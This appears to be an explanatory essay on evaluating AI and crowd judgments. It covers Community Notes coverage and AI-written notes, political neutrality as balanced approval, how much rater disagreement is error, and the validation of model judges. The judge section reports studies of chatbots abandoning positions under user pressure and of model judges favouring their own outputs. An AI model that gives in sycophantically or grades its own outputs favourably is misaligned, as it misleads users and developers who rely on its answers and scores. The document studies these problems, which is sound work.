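The notes seem accurate, at least on one subject where this is easy to check. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, cites a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, in which medical researchers judged 97% entirely accurate.

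Coverage is much worse. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.3 million notes that had at least five ratings each, and found that X had published 10.85% of them. The share depends heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
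| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

People on both sides dislike scams, so they readily agree on notes that expose them. Some of the notes on divisive topics no doubt deserved to fail, but many notes fail only because too few people rate them. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that 87.9% of notes on health never received enough ratings for a verdict either way. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and X published 7.76% of the Greek notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, slightly above the overall share.

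Notes also arrive late. For misleading health posts, the median wait for someone to write a note was 10.4 hours, and raters then took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a note reduces a post's further spread by 62% on average, but may come too late for the period when the post spreads fastest. If every note in the data had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by 53.1%.

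### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. The most prolific is the Community Writer, built by X's own team. In June 2026 it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones. Miller and colleagues describe how it works:

1. It collects posts that users have asked about and predicts which are likely to earn a published note.
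2. Two language models research each post and draft notes. One of them has had extra training on what raters found helpful in the past.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve or whose sources do not match the post.
4. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it is doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

The number of notes X publishes each day, by people and AI combined, rose 86% in about a year. AI writers have partly extended the system to posts that people had not covered. Of the posts with a published note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. These are the company's own figures, and they measure whether raters approved of the notes, not whether the notes were true. The 97% accuracy figure comes from a study published before AI writers existed.

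Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. The AI notes had wider approval than the human ones, but the improvement came mostly from centrist and left-leaning raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, after adjustments for differences between raters and between notes. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

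X nevertheless published only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. One reason is that AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came after the human ones and had fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51. The formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human ones, 0.21 to 0.18.

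### Maximum equal approval

Community Notes judges corrections to posts. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, apply a similar idea to chatbots' answers on controversial issues. They define a politically neutral response as one with maximum equal approval, which evaluators can find in two steps:

1. Discard any response that another response beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The responses that remain form the Pareto frontier.
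2. From those, choose the response y with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval, |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

Suppose evaluators have three responses to the question about the minimum wage:

| Response | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 45 points |
| Q | 70% | 68% | 69% | 2 points |
| P | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

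If the sides are equally large, R has the highest average. P has the smallest gap between the sides, but both sides prefer Q to P, so the first step removes P. Q then easily wins the second step. Without the first step, evaluators could reward a chatbot for giving answers that both sides dislike equally.

The second step can still give odd results when there are only a few responses to choose from. A response with 60% approval from one side and 62% from the other beats one with 70% and 61% because its gap is smaller, even though the first side's approval is ten points lower and the second side's is only one point higher. Evaluators could avoid this by choosing the response with the highest approval from its less satisfied side, which would favour the second response here. Stray and colleagues also tried this rule, and it made little difference to their results.

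Equal approval also gives both sides the same weight, regardless of how many people are on each. If supporters outnumbered opponents four to one, 86% of people would approve of R and about 70% would approve of Q, but Q would still win. Stray and colleagues defend this as a protection for minorities. They think that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, and that a source that reliably pleases the larger side will lose the trust of the smaller one.

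### The cost of balance

Stray and colleagues chose 20 divisive US issues, such as abortion and gun control, and took ten questions about each from Reddit. Five chatbots answered every question in their usual way. One of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer with one short paragraph for each side. Each of the 7,434 American participants gave their position on four issues, then read one answer on each issue and rated it on seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings.

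The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). The last column gives the number of issues on which each kind of answer best met the definition of neutrality.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
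| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

The usual answers of GPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude leaned liberal on average, with GPT's leaning the most. Grok's average gap was tiny, partly because its answers leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. Grok won no issues because other answers nearly always pleased both sides more.

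Each side's average score for the balanced answer was only about 0.06, or 8%, lower than for an answer that took its own side. The drop was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding, because some people objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

These scores are averages, not shares of people who agree. A score of 0.70 could mean that 80% of people agree and 20% are undecided, or that 70% strongly agree and 30% strongly disagree. The second group would be much harder to keep as users. Still, every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, which is encouraging given how strongly the participants disagreed about the issues.

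### Perceived slant and automated tests

Evaluators can also ask people directly whether an answer favours one party. In 2025 Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. People with strong views tend to see even fair coverage as biased against them, which could explain the Republicans' answers but not the Democrats'. When the researchers instructed models to be more neutral, people perceived less slant and were more interested in using the models.

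Perceived slant and balanced approval measure different things. A chatbot that refuses to discuss politics has no slant, but it would satisfy few people on either side. Similarly, neither side liked Grok's usual answers much in Stray and colleagues' study.

Developers also use automated tests, which are easy to repeat for every new version of a chatbot. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses paired prompts, which ask a model for the same kind of help from two opposing perspectives, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model judge then evaluates whether the two responses are equally helpful. If one essay has three detailed paragraphs and the other is a few bullet points, the pair fails. The judge also records refusals and whether each response acknowledges opposing views.

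Anthropic used 1,350 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of them, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model judge looks for five kinds of bias:

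- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so the judge either applies a very strict standard or flags bias where there is none.

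OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred is about politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias under this estimate.

In both tests, the company used its own model as the judge. A judge that shares the slant of the model it grades may rate that slant as neutral. Anthropic therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The two judges' overall scores for the models had a correlation of 0.86.

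This makes it less likely that Claude simply favoured its own company's models. But if each judge passes 90% of pairs, the two would agree 82% of the time by chance, so their kappa is only about 0.56. They could also miss the same problems, since Stray and colleagues found that both companies' models lean the same way. Westwood and colleagues support the objection more directly, finding that language models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased.

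### The US neutrality rules

In July 2025, the White House ordered that the AI it buys from contractors be "ideologically neutral". Under the order, language models that federal agencies buy should be truthful on matters of fact and nonpartisan. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put these two principles into their contracts. According to Stray and colleagues, AI companies responded to the order by tuning their models on various tests of neutrality.

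A requirement to be neutral means little until someone chooses a measure, because a supplier and a critic could each find a respectable test to support their case. GPT-5 did better than its predecessors on OpenAI's test but worse than most of its rivals on Anthropic's. In Stray and colleagues' study, its successor GPT-5.4 had the largest liberal lean of the five chatbots in its usual answers, but its balanced answers came closest to equal approval from both sides.

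### When one side is wrong

The order's two principles can conflict, because an answer that both sides accept may be false. Suppose a sizeable minority believes that vaccines cause autism. One response correctly states that large studies have found no link, and 90% of the majority and 20% of the minority approve of it. Another response claims that scientists are divided, and 60% of the majority and 55% of the minority approve of it. Neither response is more popular with both sides, so the rule of equal approval selects the false one.

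Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their study to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and excluding questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. But they concede in an appendix that facts and values are hard to separate. People's values affect which sources they trust, and learning what a policy does can change whether they support it. A reply about the minimum wage, for instance, has to mention whether raising it would reduce employment, a factual question that the two sides answer differently. People also disagree about which questions are factual. Someone who doubts that the climate is changing will want both sides of that question presented, and someone alarmed by climate change may think that the facts also settle whether to tax carbon.

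Even without a clear line, Stray and colleagues expect equal approval to favour accurate answers, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They would also include a position if enough people hold it, whether or not it is plausible, because they think a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy itself. They make exceptions for extreme cases such as incitement to violence. This is a serious argument for describing what people believe, but a chatbot can describe a belief and still say it is false.

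Community Notes has applied a similar rule to factual claims for years. Its usual failure is that X doesn't publish a true correction because one side rejects it. That helps explain how the notes can be so accurate while covering so little. A chatbot has to reply to every question, so requiring both sides' approval may lead it to give a vague or false answer where Community Notes would show nothing.

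Another division may matter more than political side on factual questions. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second viewpoint number for each rater and note improved predictions of ratings, and they interpret this number as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also divided them least on this second measure, and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been unhelpful. But a note that cites a health agency is unlikely to persuade people who distrust the agency, whichever party they vote for.

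Hearing both sides can still help people reach the truth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds. In others, one copy argued for a single side, which was equally likely to be right or wrong.

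| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% correct | 71.1% correct |
| Debate, sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Single adviser, sceptics | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points, which is some evidence that people with opposing beliefs can recognise the better argument. Debate did clearly better than the single adviser for people with mainstream views, but its 4.7-point advantage for sceptics could easily be due to chance.

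The comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, however, because it was wrong about half the time. The results imply that people were right about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who argued for the truth, and 37% after hearing one who argued against it. At those rates, people would have been right more often with a single adviser than with a debate if the adviser had been right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful on questions where nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, as often happens when the two sides distrust each other's experts.

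## How much disagreement is error?

People who disagree about whether vaccines cause autism cannot all be right, but people who disagree about taxing carbon may want different things. If most of the disagreement in a dataset is error, evaluators should remove it, for instance with Dawid and Skene's method. If most of it comes from different readings or values, they should keep the label distribution.

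Researchers cannot tell from the labels alone whether a rater made a slip or holds a considered opinion, because the two look the same in the data. They have therefore gone back to raters to ask the same questions again, hear their reasons or let them argue with each other.

### Repeating the question

In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. Each of four tasks had 50 texts: spotting offensive language, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether a phrase refers to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" does not). On average, workers changed their label on about a quarter of the texts.

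The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Task | Two raters agree | A rater repeats their own answer | Disagreement due to lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Inference | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Reference | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

The calculation treats each answer as partly a matter of chance. If p is the probability that a particular rater says "yes" to an item, then

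D_between = D_self + 2 Var(p)

D_between is how often two raters disagree, D_self is how often a rater disagrees with themselves, and Var(p) is the variance of p across raters. If everyone had the same p, the two disagreement rates would be equal. Across the four tasks, raters disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time. The remaining 7.5 points, or 23% of the disagreement between raters, come from lasting differences between people.

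The other 77% is not necessarily error. When judging offensive language, a rater who has a firm view of every text but slips on 15% of answers would repeat their own answer about 74% of the time. So would a careful rater who is torn on half the texts and picks at random on those. Only the first rater is making mistakes, while the second is responding to borderline texts, which a "Maybe" option would have recorded. Repeating the questions also fails to reveal consistent errors, since someone who takes every sarcastic remark literally will do so again two weeks later.

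A quarter is probably too high for ordinary data, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. But a few careless workers do not explain it, since even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of their answers, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would separate differences of opinion from ambiguous texts. To check, they had two postdoctoral researchers classify texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers' agreement with each other ranged from almost none to moderate, depending on the task (kappa 0.02 to 0.47). Their final classifications had no significant relation to how consistently the workers had answered.

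### More raters and more context

If raters make independent random errors, their answers should cluster around one value. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this on pairs of sentences. About 50 crowd workers read each pair and moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After the researchers removed unreliable workers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

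They set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other could combine several bell curves. They then checked which model better predicted the ratings they had set aside. A second peak that came from a few stray answers would not help to predict new ones.

For 20% of the pairs, the ratings had a substantial second peak, and accounting for the extra peaks generally improved the predictions. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force. More ratings would measure such a split more precisely but wouldn't remove it. For most pairs, though, a single peak was enough, so the common practice of averaging seems reasonable for them.

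This is good evidence that the disagreement on a fifth of the pairs is not just independent random error. One group of raters could still be wrong, since a shared misreading would also produce a second peak.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether disagreement arises because raters see too little context. They showed some raters two words, others two sentences, and others a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but among those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the passage ruled out picnicking while a smaller group still thought it was possible.

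Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the increase. But tired raters should give scattered answers, not answers that form separate peaks. The evidence for separate peaks was also stronger with sentences than with single words, though it hardly changed between sentences and paragraphs. Context can still help when it supplies a missing fact, such as whether the leftovers are rice or soup, but a paragraph about a canal mostly gave people more to interpret.

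### Explanations as a test

A more direct way to find errors is to ask raters to justify their labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, did this with the 500 sentence pairs that the Learning With Disagreements competition later used for its inference task. Four raters gave each pair one or more labels and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense.

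In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per preprint, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater thought the second sentence followed from the first, and another thought it contradicted the first, but both later rejected their own explanations. The other two raters had answered that the second sentence might or might not be true, because the first gives no maximum price, and all four accepted that explanation.

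Raters stood by 88.6% of their 1,933 explanations, and at least two of the other three raters accepted 82.8%. Removing the rejected ones increased agreement:

| Labels kept | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those their own author still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those at least two other raters accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The ratio of observed to chance disagreement (1 minus alpha) fell by about a quarter, from 0.65 to 0.50, when raters withdrew their own mistakes. It fell by about half, to 0.31, when their peers decided which labels were mistakes. A quarter may understate the share of disagreement that was error, because people can overlook or refuse to admit a mistake. Half probably overstates it, because discarding labels that most people reject raises agreement even when the minority's labels are reasonable. The share is therefore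 plausibly between a quarter and a half for these raters, who were trained in computational linguistics. Crowd workers would probably make more mistakes.

The result also helps explain the inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues found on inference. If most of the inconsistency came from carelessness, people would probably have disowned many of their explanations a month later, but they disowned only about one in nine. Some of the crowd workers were probably choosing between answers they could have defended equally well. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different kinds of raters.

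In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the causes of error depend on what counts as an error. When they counted any departure from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs. This result is partly circular, because they used the pattern of labels to decide which pairs were ambiguous. When they counted a label as an error only if the rater who gave it had rejected it, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs, which means raters were more likely to stand by their labels there.

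Chew and colleagues conclude that this task is closer to having a separate truth for each rater than one truth for all, but their results support a more cautious conclusion. They looked for pairs of raters who accepted each other's explanations unusually often, which would suggest a shared way of reading. This pattern accounted for only about 10% of the variation their model attributed to people and items. Much more came from how strictly each rater judged and how hard some explanations were to assess. With only four raters, one unusual person could also change the result considerably. They call the pattern evidence for differing interpretations, not proof, because two raters who regularly agree may only share a bad habit.

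*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that one of these four raters chose "might or might not be true" most often, and another most often saw a contradiction. These habits persist, so they aren't lapses of attention, but they don't necessarily reflect values either. Two people can understand a sentence the same way and still differ on how much doubt justifies answering "might or might not be true". Clearer instructions could remove that difference without suppressing anyone's opinion.

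### What discussion settles

If a disagreement comes from a missed detail, pointing out the detail should end it. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested which disagreements end this way, using 316 crowd workers and two tasks. The loosely defined task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, and the more factual one was to decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place.

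Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then put the workers into groups of three with one dissenter, and the groups discussed each disputed text in writing over two rounds. Afterwards, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

Workers also reported why they thought their group had disagreed. When everybody in a group blamed personal taste, the odds of resolving the dispute were about 88% lower than when nobody did. The odds were about 77% lower when everybody blamed a vague definition, and lower by about the same amount when everybody blamed contradictory evidence in the text. In resolved cases, workers often mentioned an overlooked detail or a false assumption.

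This fits the idea that discussion removes errors and leaves real differences. But workers gave their reasons after the discussion, so a group may have called a case a matter of taste because it had failed to agree. Once the analysis accounted for these reasons and the makeup of the groups, disputes about sarcasm were no harder to resolve than the factual ones. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from the type of task alone whether discussion will help.

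Groups can also agree without finding the right answer. They were less likely to agree when members contributed equally than when one person wrote much more than another, which suggests that some workers gave way. Workers also had a reason to give way, because they earned a $0.50 bonus for each dispute in which the whole group chose the correct answer. The study found that discussion can improve accuracy, but evaluators should treat an opinion that survives discussion as stronger evidence than one that disappears.

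### Raters' backgrounds

If people from different groups give systematically different answers, careless mistakes probably don't explain all the disagreement. DICES, a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, lets researchers compare how different groups judge chatbot safety. Many raters of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds judged whether each conversation with a chatbot was safe.

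The number of ratings affects how precisely a gap between groups can be measured. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would call a conversation unsafe, a gap of 20 percentage points. With five raters from each group, the observed gap would have a standard error of about 31 points. With 50 from each, the standard error would be about 10 points.

Even a 20-point gap between groups explains little of the disagreement between individuals. If 60% of one group and 40% of another think a conversation is unsafe, two people from the same group disagree 48% of the time and two people from different groups disagree 52% of the time. The gap still matters to a developer, because the majorities of the two groups disagree about whether the conversation is safe. One study can therefore find important differences between groups while another finds that demographics hardly help to predict anyone's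 answers.

Much of the research on other tasks has found that disagreement depends more on differences between individuals than on their demographic groups. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which age, gender, education and sexual orientation did little on their own to predict people's labels. Xu and Jurgens report that people's moral values affected their judgements of offensiveness more than their culture or where they came from. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that variation depends more on how particular people respond to particular items than on raters' characteristics or the items themselves.

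Groups can label data differently even when they share the same values. Fleisig and colleagues describe Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked wrong because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. Developers could fix that with a better translation, but this wouldn't resolve a disagreement about what counts as an insult.

### Whether experts converge

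If most disagreement came from ignorance, experts should largely agree. The physicians who judged HealthBench answers disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so medical training does not remove all disagreement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied a more subjective task, in which nine specialists in language technology and IT scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness.

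About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The paper does not give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight, so the result is only suggestive. A one-point change is also much smaller than a change from "offensive" to "not offensive".

The paper does not report how often two experts agreed. Its evidence that they differ comes indirectly from attempts to make a small language model imitate each of them. After training on a few of an expert's scores, the model gave exactly the same score as that expert 22% to 46% of the time. With another method, telling the model an expert's stated criteria made it less accurate for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues think that experts partly rely on knowledge they cannot put into words. But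 a larger model or more examples might have improved the results, and an expert who scores inconsistently is hard for any model to imitate.

This evidence is too weak to show whether experts converge on subjective questions, but it is a reason to have experts score some items twice before treating a single expert's opinion as the gold label. Otherwise, a system could lose points for disagreeing with a score that the expert would no longer give.

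### Error by task

The balance between error and real difference varies by task, and so does the strength of the evidence:

| Task | What seems to dominate | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in a text | Missing context and overlooked details | Weak: mainly the workers' own explanations |
| Inference between sentences | Different readings, with a large minority of errors | Fairly strong: several methods point the same way |
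| Sarcasm and sentiment | Vague definitions and mixed signals in the text | Weak: small studies of texts chosen for disagreement |
| Offensive language and safety | Personal values and borderline cases, with some differences between groups | Moderate: many studies, with conflicting results on demographics |
| Choosing between chatbot replies | Taste and different readings of the request | Moderate: researchers sorted the disagreements themselves |
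| Expert assessment of advice or proposals | Missing information and differing standards | Weak: few studies measure experts' consistency |

For inference, the evidence supports removing the labels that raters themselves withdraw and keeping the rest as a distribution. Removing labels that only other raters reject is riskier, because some of those will be defensible minority readings.

Evaluators can't apply the percentages from these results to a new dataset, especially as several of the studies deliberately chose disputed items. But they can measure error in their own data. In VariErr, the second round took each rater about 15 hours, compared with 26 for the first. Running such a round on a tenth of the items would add only about 6% to the raters' time, and would show how many of their own labels they still stand by.

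## Can a model stand in for human judges?

Human raters need hours to check their own labels, and hours more to grade each new set of answers. A language model can grade thousands of answers in that time, which is why much chatbot testing now relies on model judges, including those that score answers against rubrics and those that check claims one at a time. Developers defend the practice by pointing out that these judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but the strength of that defense depends on why people disagree.

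### How a model judge works

A developer who wants to grade a chatbot's responses with a model judge usually does something like this:

1. Write a prompt that describes the task and the allowed verdicts, for example "Is this reply helpful? Answer Yes or No."
2. Add the user's question and the chatbot's response, and sometimes a rubric or a reference answer. For a pairwise comparison, add a second response and ask which is better.
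3. Run the judge on every response and report the share that passed or won.

To validate the model judge, the developer has several people rate a sample of the responses, combines their ratings into a gold label for each one, and measures how often the judge matches that label. If it matches often enough, the judge grades everything else.

The result of this check applies only to the prompt the developer tested. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reworded the prompt for two judges without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict over repeated runs changed in a quarter of cases. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found that judges did worse with the instructions written for human raters than with prompts written for models.

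### Matching people who disagree

The best-known evidence for model judges comes from the 2023 paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench. GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Paying for a second person seems wasteful if they would agree with the first no more often than the model does.

This argument needs care, as a recent example shows. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether chatbots abandon a position when a user attacks it with philosophy, for instance by arguing that a commitment cannot bind anyone because there is no lasting self. GPT-4o, as the judge, compared each reply with the chatbot's original answer and marked whether the chatbot had held its position, partly given in or fully given in. Two people labelled the same 30 items. On the simpler question of whether the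 chatbot had given in at all, their kappa with each other was 0.395, while the judge's kappa with a person was between 0.405 and 0.469. The judge's kappa was 0.514 across all 152 items in the validation sample.

Au and Noronha conclude that most of the error comes from unclear cases near the boundary rather than a failure of the judge. They may be right, since nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. But with only 30 items, a kappa of 0.395 has a margin of error of about ±0.33, so it is hard to tell from this comparison whether the judge is good or mediocre. Also, when a task is vague, people agree with each other so little that a model can easily match their level of agreement.

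Suppose the chatbot clearly gave in on 20 of 100 items and clearly held its position on another 20. The other 60 are so unclear that people pick a label at random. Two people will then agree on the 40 clear items and on about half of the rest, which makes 70%, the same as in the study. Now take a judge that gets every clear item right but marks all 60 unclear ones as giving in:

| | Agreement with a person | Kappa | Items marked as giving in |
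|---|---|---|---|
| A second person | 70% | 0.40 | 50% |
| The judge | 70% | 0.40 | 80% |

The judge passes the usual test of human-level agreement but finds a much higher rate of giving in than people would. Developers can catch this fault by comparing the judge's overall rates with people's, as well as the individual labels.

They should also look at clear and disputed items separately. Subasic and colleagues, who work at the freelancing company Upwork, hired professional writers to produce conversations and had language models suggest the next line at each point. Five raters compared each suggestion with what the writer had written. The raters' average kappa was 0.33, and the judges' results depended heavily on how far they agreed:

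| Raters who gave the most common answer | Match with that answer, judge using a 1–5 scale | Match with that answer, judge saying yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 34% | 75.5% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 38% | 80% |
| All 5 | 63% | 93% |

A judge that does well on items where everyone agrees may therefore do much worse on the rest, and raters fully agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Unclear items do not account for all the errors, though, because even when all five raters gave the same answer, the judge using the 1–5 scale gave a different answer more than a third of the time.

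### Order, length and a judge's own outputs

Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern. In a pairwise comparison, the order of the responses can affect which one wins. Yagubyan ran two small OpenAI models as judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs of responses. With GPT-4o-mini, the response shown first won most of the runs on 21 of the 29 pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini it did so on 17, which could easily be chance. (The paper also states that the order varied at random between runs, so some of this may be a preference for particular responses rather than for first place.)

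The standard remedy for a judge's bias toward the first response is to ask twice with the order swapped. If the judge picks whichever response comes first, each response wins once and the developer records a tie. This prevents an unfair win, but it loses information when one response was slightly better and the bias hid the difference.

Earlier studies found that model judges also favour longer responses and certain formatting. Validation against human preferences can easily miss this, because voters in public arenas often have the same taste. A judge that always picked the longer answer would agree with those voters more often than chance, and a developer might take that as evidence that the judge recognises quality.

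Earlier studies have also reported that models favour their own outputs. Suppose chatbots A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and A is built on the same model as the judge. The judge passes 90% of the correct answers from both, but it passes 60% of A's wrong answers and only 40% of B's. A then scores 54 + 24 = 78 and B scores 54 + 16 = 70, although they are equally accurate. Using a judge from a third company avoids this, though that judge will have biases of its own.

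### When "yes" and "no" are both reasonable

Raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable may pick different answers when the form accepts only one, yet validation usually assumes that each item has one right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examines what happens when people and model judges pick differently in such cases.

Suppose the question is whether a comment is toxic. A human rater finds both answers reasonable for every comment in a set, and so does Judge A. When forced to choose, the human says "yes" 80% of the time and Judge A says it 20% of the time. Both say "yes" on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of comments and both say "no" on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so they agree on only 32%. Judge B, meanwhile, treats "yes" as the only reasonable answer:

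| | Reasonable answers | "Yes" under forced choice | Agreement with the human, forced choice | Agreement with the human, marking every reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | yes and no | 80% | – | – |
| Judge A | yes and no | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Judge B | yes | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Forced choice, where each rater must pick a single answer, makes Judge B look far better than Judge A, even though Judge A's assessment matches the human's. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because kappa is zero for both judges. The problem disappears if everyone can mark all the answers they find reasonable, which the paper calls a "response set".

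Collecting more forced choices would not solve the problem. If 80% of raters say "yes", all the raters might have found both answers reasonable, or 80% might have accepted only "yes" and 20% only "no". The paper proves that forced choices reveal the response sets (the answers each rater finds reasonable) only if the form covers every case, for instance with a clearly defined "Maybe" option.

The final version of the paper reports experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges picked by the usual validation method performed up to 31% worse than judges picked with response sets. Performance means how well a judge does its intended job, such as making the same decisions as people about which outputs to block. In an earlier version with eight models, that method ranked the best judge for the toxicity task seventh.

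The 31% figure is an upper end, and on some tasks the usual method picked the best judge anyway. The researchers had people's forced choices but not their response sets, so they simulated the response sets by varying one number, the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They could measure this probability for the model judges, and it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 on one test of how fluently summaries read. This is good evidence that models resolve unclear cases differently from one another, but it is less certain how much people's real response sets would change the choice of judge.

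Response sets also leave more of the decision to the person who uses the judge. A forum for children might remove any comment that a fair share of raters could reasonably call toxic, while a forum for political debate might remove only those that nearly everyone would. Forced choices make raters settle unclear cases in their own way, and neither forum can undo those choices.

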